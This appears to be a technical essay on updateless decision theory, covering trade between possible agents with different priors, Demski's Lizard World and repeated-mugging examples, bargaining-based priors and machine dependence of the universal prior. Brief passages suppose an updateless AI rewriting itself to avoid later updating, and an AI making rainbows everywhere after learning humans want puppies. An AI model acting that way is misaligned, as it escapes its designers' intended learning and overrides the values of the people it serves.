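Updateless players with the priors in the example accept the bet and pay when they lose. Player 1 would have refused if it had started from the uniform prior, even though in every state its information would have led it to the same beliefs as its actual prior does. Updateful players who must decide after receiving their information never agree to the bet, because one of them always expects to lose. In states 1 to 3, player 1 knows that it would lose $9. In states 4 and 5, player 2 sees a 2/3 chance of losing $11 and a 1/3 chance of winning $9, for an expected loss of about $4.33.

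Player 1's updated beliefs fit any prior that gives {1, 2, 3} a total weight of w, divides it equally among the three states, and divides the rest equally between the other two. An updateless player needs to know w, but nobody could work it out from the player's updated beliefs. Requiring consistency doesn't determine w either. Hellman and Pintér prove that a single player is safe from a money pump, a set of bets that exploits a mismatch between prior and updated beliefs, whenever its prior is a weighted average of its possible updated beliefs, and every value of w meets this condition. Only w = 3/5 also fits player 2's beliefs, but player 1 has no obvious reason to adopt a prior just because it suits someone else.

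This makes it harder for possible agents to trade, since each has to predict the other's prior, which the other's ordinary beliefs may not reveal. It also creates an incentive to mislead. A gets a better rate if B thinks A gives B's world a low probability, because A then seems to require more in return. B likewise benefits from seeming to give A's world a low probability.

### Trade between resolute agents

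Halevy (2004), in *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents*, constructs a case in which agents who stick to their earlier plans trade even without different priors. His agents make resolute choices, meaning that after learning that some event did not occur, they still take into account what their original contract would have given them if it had.

Alice and Bob have a contract with old terms for each of two states, and they consider replacing it with one that has new terms for both. Alice prefers new terms in exactly one state, no matter which, then old terms in both, then new terms in both. Bob prefers new terms in both states, then old terms in both, then new terms in only one. Beforehand, neither contract is better for both of them.

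Alice then learns which state is actual, while Bob learns nothing. In state 1, she compares the new and old terms for state 1 while holding the terms for state 2 at their old value. The new contract then looks like her favourite mixture, so she wants to switch. She wants to switch in state 2 for the same reason. Bob can't tell the states apart, so he sees the new contract as new terms in both and agrees. It is common knowledge that they both want to trade, although Alice preferred the old contract at the start. If Bob had also learned the state, he would have seen a mixture and refused.

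Alice trades because her preferences violate the Sure Thing Principle, not because of different priors. Under that principle, a choice between two contracts should not depend on states where they give the same result. Halevy proves that agents who satisfy the principle and are consistent over time, including expected-utility maximisers, do not trade in this way. Alice also isn't updateless in the sense used here, because she decides about each state separately and ignores that she will make the same decision in the other. If she compared whole policies, she would see that switching in both states leads to the contract she likes least. So the swap of gardens and libraries depends on the agents' different priors, and their willingness to stick to a plan is not enough to explain it.

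### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) discusses agreements with the same structure as the swap. In its example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some people there want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the traditional way of life. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone is in favour, but each group would probably oppose the bridge if it shared the other's expectations.

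Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. The Pareto principle, which is basic to welfare economics, requires an outside observer to endorse whatever everyone prefers. Mongin argues that people's preferences give the observer a reason only if the reasons behind them do, and here those reasons conflict. The observer isn't committed to opposing the bridge either. No one has been irrational, since Mongin assumes that each person maximises expected utility with their own probability and utility function. He doesn't assume a shared prior, and he shows that spurious unanimity is common. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, two people who have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many choices.

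His formal example is the same swap described in different terms. One person thinks an event is likely and prefers one outcome, while the other thinks it unlikely and prefers another. Both choose the act that gives the first person's favourite if the event occurs and the second person's favourite if it doesn't. In the swap, A thinks B's world is probably the actual one and wants gardens there, while B wants libraries in A's world.

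This causes trouble for Armstrong's joint function. Suppose we try to represent the agreement between A and B by a single agent who gives B's world probability q and values gardens at v and libraries at w per unit. For each unit of resources, this agent gains

(2q − 1)(v − w)

from the swap. The product is positive only if the agent thinks B's world more probable and values gardens more, as A does, or thinks A's world more probable and values libraries more, as B does. An impartial agent with v = w is indifferent to a swap that both parties want. Mongin reports a general theorem of this kind. If an observer maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions the observer must adopt one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities. A stronger form of the Pareto principle leads to outright contradiction. The souls in the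 pre-existence deal therefore can't turn every bargain they would accept into one function for whoever comes to exist, unless they first agree on a prior.

Mongin considers requiring the observer to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about both probabilities and utilities. This avoids the theorem, but he doesn't think it solves the problem, because people can agree about a probability and still be wrong in a way the observer can detect. Suppose two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls. Each draws a white one, and so thinks it unlikely that the total number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears both opinions can infer that both balls are white, so the total is two, which is even. People with different information can correct one another in this way, but two agents whose disagreement lies in their priors can't, because they have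 no hidden evidence to exchange.

Sharing a set of priors may not be enough either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility theorems for agents with imprecise beliefs to spurious unanimity. Its first theorem is that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting individual tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors.

### Mistaken or only subjective?

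Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish trade based on different tastes, which cannot be wrong, from trade based on incompatible beliefs, which suggests that somebody may be mistaken. They propose that a change should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single belief, which nobody has to hold, would justify each person's preference.

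In the two-agent deal, this means both agents must be willing to accept the rate t at some single odds r. A accepts only if r is above c/(ht), and B accepts only if r is below g/(dt). Such an r exists exactly when gh > cd, whatever the rate. Every deal in the table at the start of this section therefore passes, because each unit given up produces three for the other side. The swap of gardens and libraries fails, because A would need odds above 1 and B would need odds below 1.

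A productive exchange can still include a large bet. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1/2, the agents could settle on five units from B for each unit from A. B accepts because it thinks A's world is twice as probable as its own. By A's prior, B's expected gain is 1 unit and its expected loss is 3⅓. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test that excludes this bargain, requiring that every agent prefer the deal under each agent's beliefs. The agents would accept any rate from 1/6 to 6, but only rates between 2/3 and 3/2 pass this test. With r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1/4, no rate passes. When each agent favours its own world, every rate they would accept passes, because each judges the deal by the prior that makes it look worse. Treutlein considers it more plausible that agents give extra weight to their own type. If that is also true of priors, disagreement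 will mostly make possible agents miss good deals and seldom lead them into bad ones.

These tests assume that each agent has definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for agents without definite probabilities, so an agent unsure which prior to use might have a legitimate reason to make a trade that fails the test.

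Failing the tests doesn't show that either agent made a mistake. Under the Harsanyi doctrine, a disagreement between agents with the same information and the same training would suggest one. Different information can't explain this disagreement, because an updateless agent's prior comes before all its evidence, but agents from different possible worlds may have had nothing in common, including their training. Learning which world is actual won't settle the question either. If it is A's world, A had given that a probability of 1/3, so the result hardly refutes A's prior.

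It is also unclear whether the disagreement is about probability. Mongin sets aside cases in which the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Suppose A thinks the two worlds equally probable but cares twice as much about gardens in B's world as about gardens in its own. It will rank every policy exactly as it would if it cared about them equally and gave B's world a probability of 2/3. Updating on evidence multiplies each world's probability by how likely the evidence was in that world, and this factor is the same under both descriptions. The agent's choices depend on each world's probability multiplied by the value it places on gardens there, and the ratio of these products between the two worlds is therefore also the same under both. So we can't tell from the agent's choices which description is right, whether it is updateful or updateless. If A and B differ only in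 how much they care about each world, the swap is an ordinary trade based on tastes, and both gain from it. If they differ about which world is likely to exist, and there is a right answer, at least one of them has made a bad bet.

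## A broad prior that contains a world rewarding the opposite behaviour

In the deals so far, the prior contained only the worlds that the story mentioned, but a realistic agent's prior would contain many more. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) shows how one extra world can reverse an updateless agent's answer to the counterfactual mugging.

Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The Lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. Their offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, because an agent that refuses Omega on Earth in order to collect a reward in Lizard World is responding to an incentive from a world it knows it isn't in. That is updateless behaviour, so the Lizards have to make an exception for it.

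Let L be the prior probability of Lizard World, 1 − L that of Earth, and R the value in dollars of the Lizards' reward for an agent that would refuse Omega. Before the coin is tossed on Earth, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. The agent therefore refuses if

LR > (1 − L) × 4,950.

If L is 1/2, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If L is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion, but another hypothesis can specify richer Lizards. Even a prior that favours simple worlds need not lower L as fast as R grows, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A cap on utility would help. If no reward can be worth more than $1 billion, the Lizards can change the decision only if worlds like theirs have a combined weight above about one in 200,000.

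The prior will presumably also contain worlds whose inhabitants reward updateless behaviour. If these have a total weight of M and offer the same reward, the agent refuses when

(L − M)R > (1 − L − M) × 4,950.

When L and M are equal, the rewards cancel out and the agent pays. But if both weights are small and the reward is $1 trillion, L needs to exceed M by only about five in a billion for the agent to refuse. A prior would have to be almost exactly symmetrical to avoid this, and which weight is larger depends on details of the prior's construction unrelated to Omega.

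### Omega returns every week about the same coin

In Demski's other example, which doesn't need Lizards, Omega comes back a week after the first mugging and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

Demski assumes that later payments count for less, which keeps the totals finite. Suppose a dollar n weeks from now counts as δⁿ dollars, with δ slightly below 1. By the agent's prior, paying in week n adds δⁿ × $4,950 to the value of the policy. This is positive for every n, so a policy that stops at any point is worth less than one that carries on. The agent already knew the result of the toss when it made the first payment, and it learns nothing new about the coin from the hundredth request, so if the first payment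 was right by its prior, the hundredth is too.

The example is uncomfortable because the agent never benefits in its own world. Ignoring the discount, paying for a hundred weeks has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000. The expected value is the same if Omega tosses a new coin every week, but the risk of losing money is much lower. An agent that always pays then loses money overall only if all hundred coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With one coin, the probability is 1/2, and the agent knows it has lost as soon as it hears the first request.

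Demski also describes a version in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. As with Armstrong's question about 17 × 19, the agent then makes sacrifices for a world that was never logically possible.

One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that the repeated mugging resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. An agent willing to pay $100 once for a 50% chance of $10,000 has no obvious reason to refuse when both sums are larger. Demski accepts that the example mostly appeals to people who already share the worry, and expects Lizard World to be more convincing.

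### Why the agent can't simply leave the Lizards out

Decision theorists who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually assume that the agent's prior matches the story. Demski thinks it is more realistic to suppose that the agent has existed for some time and has gradually gathered evidence that it faces this problem. The stories often include such evidence, for example a long public record of Omega's correct predictions. But the agent can learn from this record that Omega is honest only if its prior gave some weight to worlds with an honest Omega, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An agent that must be able to learn about almost any world needs a broad prior, which is likely to include some Lizards.

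The extra worlds would usually do no harm. As Dai's urn example showed, an updateless agent can use evidence just as an updateful one does, because its actions after an observation normally matter only in worlds where it makes that observation. The Lizards are an exception, because the agent's reward in their world depends on what it would do after seeing Earth, even though it never sees Earth there. So however much the agent learns about Earth, the Lizards keep their original weight in its decisions.

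An agent with a narrow prior can't learn which problem it faces. If the prior is broad, the agent may learn this and still act for the benefit of worlds it knows to be imaginary. Demski concludes that updateless decision theory "solves" the counterfactual mugging only if we assume that the learning has already happened and that nothing else in the prior interferes.

An imaginary critic in the essay sees no problem here, because an updateless agent gives up the best outcome on Earth only for a good reason, and a large enough chance of a large enough reward is one. Demski answers that this is a good reason only if the prior is good. The usual thought experiments stipulate a good prior: the coin is fair, so 1/2 is the right probability to use. Nothing comparable makes 1/2, or one in a million, the right probability for Lizard World.

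Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* calls a decision problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's expectations match what objectively happens, and holds that bad results in a miscalibrated problem shouldn't count against a decision theory. By that standard, an agent that gives half its prior to Lizards in a problem that contains none has a bad prior, and we learn little about updatelessness from its refusal. But Demski doesn't think calibration is always realistic, because agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and Bayesian updating is not guaranteed to correct them. Demski would therefore give up calibration, but only in exchange for guarantees about what the agent will learn.

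### Whether every Bayesian has this problem

One commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that this problem was specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian would avoid apples for life if they thought it fairly probable that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating them. The commenter suggested that a reasonable prior would give little weight to such Gods, or to Lizards, and that working out what a reasonable prior contains is a philosophical problem.

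Demski replied that updateful agents have the apple problem but have ways to deal with it. A hypothesis about a God assigns probabilities to observations, so evidence can count against it. A simplicity prior should either penalise a strange hypothesis for its complexity or let it gain weight only when the evidence supports it. A designer can also correct the agent's value estimates directly by telling it which outcomes to expect from which actions.

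None of this helps much against the Lizards. An updateless agent uses only their prior weight, so evidence doesn't matter, and correcting the agent's estimates doesn't reduce that weight either. Simplicity may not exclude them, because the hypothesis doesn't need to describe Earth if the Lizards reward updateful behaviour in any world. Demski adds that if utility is bounded, a reward spread over many worlds gives the agent less incentive in each. The Lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents who refuse such muggings in every other world.

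The reply is convincing about the Lizards but less convincing about the commenter's own example. If the God never intervenes before the agent dies, the agent sees the same evidence whether or not the God exists. Updating leaves the odds unchanged, so an updateful agent has to rely on its prior too. But Lizard World looks nothing like Earth, so an updateful agent can dismiss it by observing its surroundings. Strange hypotheses that fit all the evidence are a problem for both kinds of agent. An updateless agent also has to deal with the ones that its evidence has refuted, and a broad prior contains a great many of these.

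### Requiring the agent to learn in the end

Demski proposes two conditions that would prevent an agent from serving imaginary worlds forever. Let Pₙ be the agent's prior updated on its first n observations, so that P₀ is the original prior. The first condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility by Pₙ. Since n can be zero, the decisions must eventually be best by the original prior too. An agent can therefore meet the condition only if the same actions are eventually best by both its prior and each updated version.

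A prior with sufficiently generous Lizards can violate this condition. Suppose Omega offers a mugging every week for ever, each with a new coin, and the Lizards reward only an agent who would refuse every time. Once the agent has updated on seeing Earth, its probabilities favour paying for future coins. If the Lizards' reward is large enough, P₀ favours refusing all of them, so no policy can satisfy both. The endless mugging on a single coin causes the same conflict, because P₀ always favours paying, while any version updated on the result favours refusing.

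Learning-UDT therefore restricts the choice of prior, and it is unclear which priors satisfy this restriction. Demski leaves open whether any prior that does is rich enough for an agent to learn about arbitrary decision problems, including counterfactual muggings.

Under the second condition, Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows updateless decision theory with the prior P_f(t), where f increases without limit. So the agent is updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each of them.

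For example, suppose the agent makes one observation a week and f(t) = t/2, rounded down. In week 20, the agent decides using the beliefs it would have had after ten weeks. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays, because the prior it is using doesn't yet include the result of the latest toss. If Omega instead keeps asking for payment over a coin whose result the agent learned in week 10, the agent pays from week 10 to week 19, losing $1,000 in total, and then stops. The Lizards lose their influence in the same way, once the prior in use includes the observation that the agent is on Earth.

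But the definition doesn't specify how fast f should grow. With f(t) = t, the agent updates on everything immediately and never pays. Demski wants a slower rate, so that the agent still learns to pay when the coins are independent, but many slower rates would work. With f(t) = t/2, an agent that learns the result in week 100 pays a hundred times instead of ten. So the amount a merely possible partner receives depends on an arbitrary schedule, and somebody who knew the schedule could get more from the agent by waiting before raising the matter.

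*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an earlier method that also lets an agent decide from a less informed position than its current one. The agent runs a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. After running it only briefly, the agent picks a policy for using what the inductor will find out later. This method handles several problems that seem to call for updateless reasoning about logic, though according to the post it is unlikely to give much insight into why. In Eventual Learning, by contrast, the position the agent decides from keeps moving forward.

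Demski's imaginary critic points out a drawback of the moving standpoint. In week 10 of the single-coin mugging, under its current prior, the agent still prefers to pay for ever, but it can foresee that it will stop in week 20. It would bind itself now to keep paying if it could. Demski answers that updateless agents might modify themselves too. One with a broad prior could easily rewrite itself out of ignorance, and if humans can see that updatelessness interferes with learning, so can the agent. The stability results that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 don't resolve the critic's complaint about Eventual Learning.

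A commenter on the 2024 essay went further, arguing that updateless agents probably would change themselves, because a decision made today may be correlated with different things from a decision made later. If a human programs a machine to take some action, that choice may correlate mostly with the choices of humans and other evolved species. If the machine makes the same choice a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice may correlate mostly with the choices of other superintelligences. The earlier agent might therefore not want the later one to act on its own correlations. Demski replied that any proof of stability needs assumptions, and that one could assume both choices have the same correlations. The commenter agreed that this would probably block the argument, but thought the assumption too strong to rely on in practice.

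A review posted under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that perfect updatelessness is incompatible with learning, and proposes that agents be updateless about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would eventually stop paying for the digit of π but keep paying for the coin. It would seemingly also keep giving weight to the Lizards, because their existence is a question of physics.

### Limiting the links between worlds

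One could restrict how far the worlds in the agent's prior can depend on one another, instead of changing how the agent decides. For example, what the agent does on Earth might affect Lizard World only for a limited time. The agent would then remain fully updateless and still end up behaving as if it had learned.

The critic objects that this is advice to be deluded unless reality also limits such links, and Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World or an Omega who keeps coming back. Demski compares the restriction to an assumption researchers often make about trial-and-error learning, that there are no traps, such as fatal actions. Real environments do contain fatal actions, and an agent that might die from any experiment can't learn safely, so researchers may have to assume there are no traps in order to study learning at all. The assumption helps them prove theorems, but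 it doesn't give an agent that suspects a trap any reason to ignore that suspicion.

Another, more tentative justification from Demski is that a realistic version of updatelessness might limit the links between worlds automatically. Whether two worlds are linked depends on what the agent believes. In the counterfactual mugging, the link is the agent's belief that Omega's prediction matches what the agent would really do. An agent with finite computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. Even so, a single belief about a sufficiently generous Lizard World is enough to reverse the decision about Omega.

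### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Garrabrant and another researcher, Diffractor, suggested to Demski that an agent could treat its choice of policy as a bargain between possible worlds. The agent would divide its prior into hypotheses and select a policy by bargaining between them, for instance with the Nash bargaining solution. That policy could still be the best one by some prior, but the bargaining would determine the weights, so heads on a fair coin might no longer get a weight of 1/2. Demski hoped this would justify ignoring worlds like the Lizards', on the grounds that their demands are too large.

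In Demski's example of a mugging with a limited budget, the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times about the same coin. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, which is the Nash bargaining solution if the agent would end up with nothing in either world when bargaining fails.

| Number of payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
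| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An ordinary updateless agent would maximize its average payoff by paying five times, while the bargaining agent pays only twice. The bargaining agent would still pay twice if Omega raised the prize from $10,000 to $1,000,000, so a mugger couldn't get more out of it just by promising more. Two payments are as good as any other number only under the prior that gives heads a probability of 1/101, which is the threshold from the original mugging.

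The result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If each world would keep $250, the best number of payments is one. If each would keep the whole $500, the tails world can only lose by paying, so the agent never pays. Demski acknowledges that the tails world has no motive to bargain over this mugging by itself, but imagines it might agree to a mugging as part of a larger deal.

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns the idea into a definite rule. If bargaining fails, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Call this policy π₀, and write Eᵢ(π) for the expected utility of a policy π according to hypothesis i. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product, over all hypotheses, of the gains

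Eᵢ(π) − Eᵢ(π₀).

The motivating example is an AI whose builders don't know whether humans really value puppies or rainbows. The builders give each possibility a probability of 1/2. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will find out the truth within seconds. If each hypothesis concerns only what happens in its own world, making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected utility of 95, against 50 for making rainbows regardless, so an updateless AI behaves as though it had updated on what it found out.

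But a hypothesis might also give value to what the AI would have done in the other world, just as Armstrong's souls cared about worlds in which they never existed. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a term from Diffractor. If both hypotheses give equal weight to the two worlds, making rainbows everywhere is worth 100 and making what humans value is still worth 95. An ordinary updateless AI therefore fills the universe with rainbows even after it learns that humans want puppies.

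Bargaining prevents this. An updateful AI would make whatever humans value, and any change that produced more rainbows would produce fewer puppies. Since one hypothesis could gain only if the other lost, the AI keeps the updateful policy. Under a prior that gave the rainbow hypothesis 9/19 instead of 1/2, this policy would score as high as any other. Demski calls the prior that results from bargaining "fair" and the original one "honest".

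One commenter thought it was correct to make rainbows everywhere, because under either hypothesis it does not matter which world is actual, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the 50-50 split describes what people want. But if it describes their uncertainty about values they already have, filling the universe with rainbows risks a disaster they could have avoided.

The rule works less well in the example that prompted it. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses. The updateful policy is to refuse Omega, and the Lizards reward refusal, so they get everything they want if bargaining fails. Any policy of paying makes Lizard World worse off. The agent therefore refuses even if L is one in a million and the reward is only $1,000, when an ordinary updateless agent would pay. Bargaining protects Earth from worlds that reward something unusual, such as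 burning money, but it lets a world that rewards updateful behaviour veto any departure from that behaviour.

A different starting point would remove the veto. Suppose the agent chooses at random, once and for all, between always refusing, with probability p, and always paying. Measure each world's gain from the worst it could get out of this choice, which is nothing in both cases. Lizard World gains pR and Earth gains (1 − p) × 4,950. If we also weight the worlds by their prior probabilities, as Garrabrant's rule does, the agent maximises

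L ln(pR) + (1 − L) ln((1 − p) × 4,950).

The best choice is p = L. If L is one in a million, the agent refuses with that probability, however much the Lizards offer. Demski hoped for this result in 2024, but it no longer guarantees that every hypothesis will do at least as well as under the updateful policy.

Demski points out another difficulty with very broad priors. If one hypothesis has a utility function that is the exact negative of another's, a change that helps one must hurt the other, and a change that affects neither gives both a gain of zero. The product is then zero even if everybody else benefits, so the rule ranks the improvement no higher than the updateful policy. In a broad enough set of hypotheses, every utility function has such an opposite, and no change can benefit everyone. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that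 it very probably includes human values. A coalition without the Lizards would let the agent pay Omega again, but whoever chose the members would decide which possible worlds the agent has to satisfy.

How the prior is divided into hypotheses matters too. If heads and tails on Earth belong to one hypothesis, that hypothesis gains from a policy of paying, but if they are separate, the tails hypothesis blocks the payment. In *Coherent Care*, Demski tentatively suggests dividing worlds according to what the agent might turn out to care about. An agent that is certain of its values then has only one hypothesis and is an ordinary updateless agent. An agent that regards every fact as relevant to what it cares about is fully updateful, and may refuse to pay Omega because it wants money only in the actual world.

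*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, inspired Demski's essays. In it, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities. That wouldn't remove the Lizards, since they are in the prior from the start. According to a comment on the 2024 essay, however, the original idea also let the agent revise its prior through philosophical reflection on how priors should be set. An agent might then reduce the Lizards' weight because it had found a better principle for assigning weights. Unlike updating, this would need a reason that doesn't depend on having looked and found no Lizards.

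## One simplicity prior written in two programming languages

The evidence can't supply a better principle for weighing the Lizards, and the usual candidate is simplicity. Its best-known formal version is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This prior treats each possible world as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to worlds that short programs can produce.

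Defining a simplicity prior requires choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that is in effect the programming language in which program length is measured. If you write a program for this machine by tossing a fair coin for each bit, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The prior probability of a world is the chance that such a random program produces it, which is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that do. For finite outputs, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, this sum is within a constant factor of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the output's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a million random coin tosses almost certainly need a program of about a million bits.

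Dai's procedure for updateless choice requires a weight for every program that might be the world. The universal prior supplies these weights, but they depend on the choice of reference machine.

### How much a change of machine can matter

Let U and V be two reference machines. Because U is universal, it can run any program written for V once it has read an interpreter, a fixed string of bits that makes it behave like V. If the interpreter is a bits long, a world that takes n bits on V takes at most n + a bits on U. Likewise, an interpreter of b bits lets V run programs written for U. So there is a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on the world x, such that

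|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

By the invariance theorem, switching programming languages changes the length of a world's shortest program by at most a constant number of bits. Each bit changes the world's prior weight by a factor of two, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million. The odds between two worlds can change even more, because one program may get longer while the other gets shorter. If the switch lengthens programs by at most *a* bits and shortens them by at most *b* bits, the odds change by at most a factor of 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

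Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the constant is harmless if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, because the complexity per symbol converges to the same value on both. But if we fix the string before choosing the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. A possible partner's world is one particular string, so whoever picks the machine afterwards can give that world almost any weight.

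Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how easily this can be done. A string of a million coin tosses has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on an ordinary machine. A second machine could print this string if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise run the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2. Every other output keeps half its old probability, so inspecting those outputs alone would reveal little that looked odd. Somebody who wanted an agent to serve a particular partner could favour that partner's world in the same way.

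Nobody would choose such a language without an ulterior motive. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) expresses the hope that the constant stays small between natural programming languages, but for trade between possible agents it would have to be very small.

### The same two worlds on machines U and V

Suppose the shortest program for B's world takes 100 bits on U and the shortest for A's takes 110. On V, they take 120 and 105 bits. If we treat a world's weight as exactly 2 to the minus its program length, the prior odds of B's world to A's are 2¹⁰ on U and 2⁻¹⁵ on V. The table uses the losses and gains from the earlier two-agent deal, in which each unit one side gives up produces three for the other.

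| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Program for B's world | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Program for A's world | 110 bits | 105 bits |
| Prior odds of B's world to A's | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |
| Who refuses to swap one unit for one unit? | B | A |
| Units from B for each unit from A | 1/3,072 to 3/1,024 | 10,923 to 98,304 |
| Nash bargaining solution if each has ten units | A gives 10, B gives about 1/61 | A gives about 1/2,000, B gives 10 |

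A one-for-one swap needs odds between 1/3 and 3, a ninefold range that is about 3.2 bits wide (log₂ 9). Since program lengths are whole numbers of bits, the two programs can differ in length by at most one bit. On U, B's world is far too probable for B to agree, and on V it is far too improbable for A to agree. The constant factor we ignored by counting only the shortest programs could by itself be larger than this range.

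If the terms can be scaled, a deal is possible on both machines, but each bit added to B's program doubles what B has to give in return. Moving from U to V shifts the relative length of the programs by 25 bits, about as much information as three typed characters, so the acceptable rates on V are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times those on U. On each machine the highest acceptable rate is nine times the lowest, so a shift of four bits or more is enough to leave no rate that is acceptable on both. Under the Nash solution, A gives away everything it has if the machine is U, but almost nothing if it is V.

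A and B might also use different machines, and so have different priors even though both use "the" universal prior. If A uses V and B uses U, each thinks its own world much more probable than the other's, and no deal is possible. If they swap machines, each thinks the other's world more probable, and both will accept any rate from 1/3,072 to 98,304. The first arrangement seems more likely, because agents probably design languages for easily describing what they often encounter, which would tend to shorten the program for their own world.

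### The defence from convergence

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Suppose two observers watch a sequence of digits and consider only two hypotheses, that every digit is a one or that a fair coin determines each digit. The first observer uses U, which makes the all-ones hypothesis 1,024 times as probable as the coin. The second uses V, which makes it 32,768 times less probable than the coin. They then see 40 ones in a row. A fair coin would produce this with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so both observers multiply their odds in favour of all ones by 2⁴⁰. The odds are now 2⁵⁰ for the first observer and 2²⁵ for the second, so both are practically certain that the next digit will be a one.

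If a prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis and one of those hypotheses is true, its predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability one. Two universal priors therefore almost always end up agreeing, although Sterkenburg notes that for any pair there are some sequences on which they never do.

The extra loss a predictor can suffer from a bad choice of machine is also limited. Suppose its loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total loss can exceed that of somebody who knew the truth by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. If a different machine lowers the weight to 2⁻¹²⁰, the limit rises to 120 bits. Spread over a million predictions, an extra 20 bits is negligible.

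Nobody can compute the universal prior. Doing so would require knowing which programs will eventually produce a given output and which will run for ever without producing it. The usual answer is a computable approximation. According to Sterkenburg, Neth (2023) argues that defenders can't appeal to approximations to deal with incomputability and also appeal to convergence to deal with the choice of machine, because different approximations need not converge.

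An argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. For any computable predictor, a program can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it. Another predictor might learn it easily. For example, if the first predictor always gives both digits a probability of 1/2, the sequence could be all zeros. Any predictor that looks for repetition will soon expect zeros, while the first will keep giving both digits a probability of 1/2, so the two will disagree for ever.

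Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method is truly universal. A usable method must be computable, but no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, relaxes the requirement of computability. A program can approximate the universal prior from below, getting closer at each step. But predictions are ratios of two such probabilities, and the program's estimates of them are only guaranteed to converge on the right value eventually, so the next estimate may be worse than the last. Any usable method must therefore make restrictive assumptions about the world, and Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to examine those assumptions than to aim for universality.

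### Why convergence doesn't help an updateless agent

Even without Neth's dilemma, convergence would not determine how much A owes B. Once an updateful A learns that it is in its own world, it assigns B's world a probability of zero, whichever machine it uses. Two updateful agents, one using U and the other V, would therefore agree completely and give B nothing. An updateless agent still evaluates its policy at odds of 1,024 to 1 or 1 to 32,768, depending on the machine, however much it has observed.

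In the example of the digits, the first observer's odds are 2²⁵ times the second's both before and after the 40 ones, because updating multiplies both by the same number. The observers come to agree only because both their probabilities approach one. An updateless agent doesn't use those updated probabilities to compare worlds, so the full disagreement still affects its decisions. A predictor that starts with 20 bits too little weight on the truth loses only a limited amount of accuracy in total. But if a change of machine adds 20 bits to the program for an updateless agent's own world and none to its partner's, the agent has to give about a million times as much in return for the same help, and no later observation will reduce that amount.

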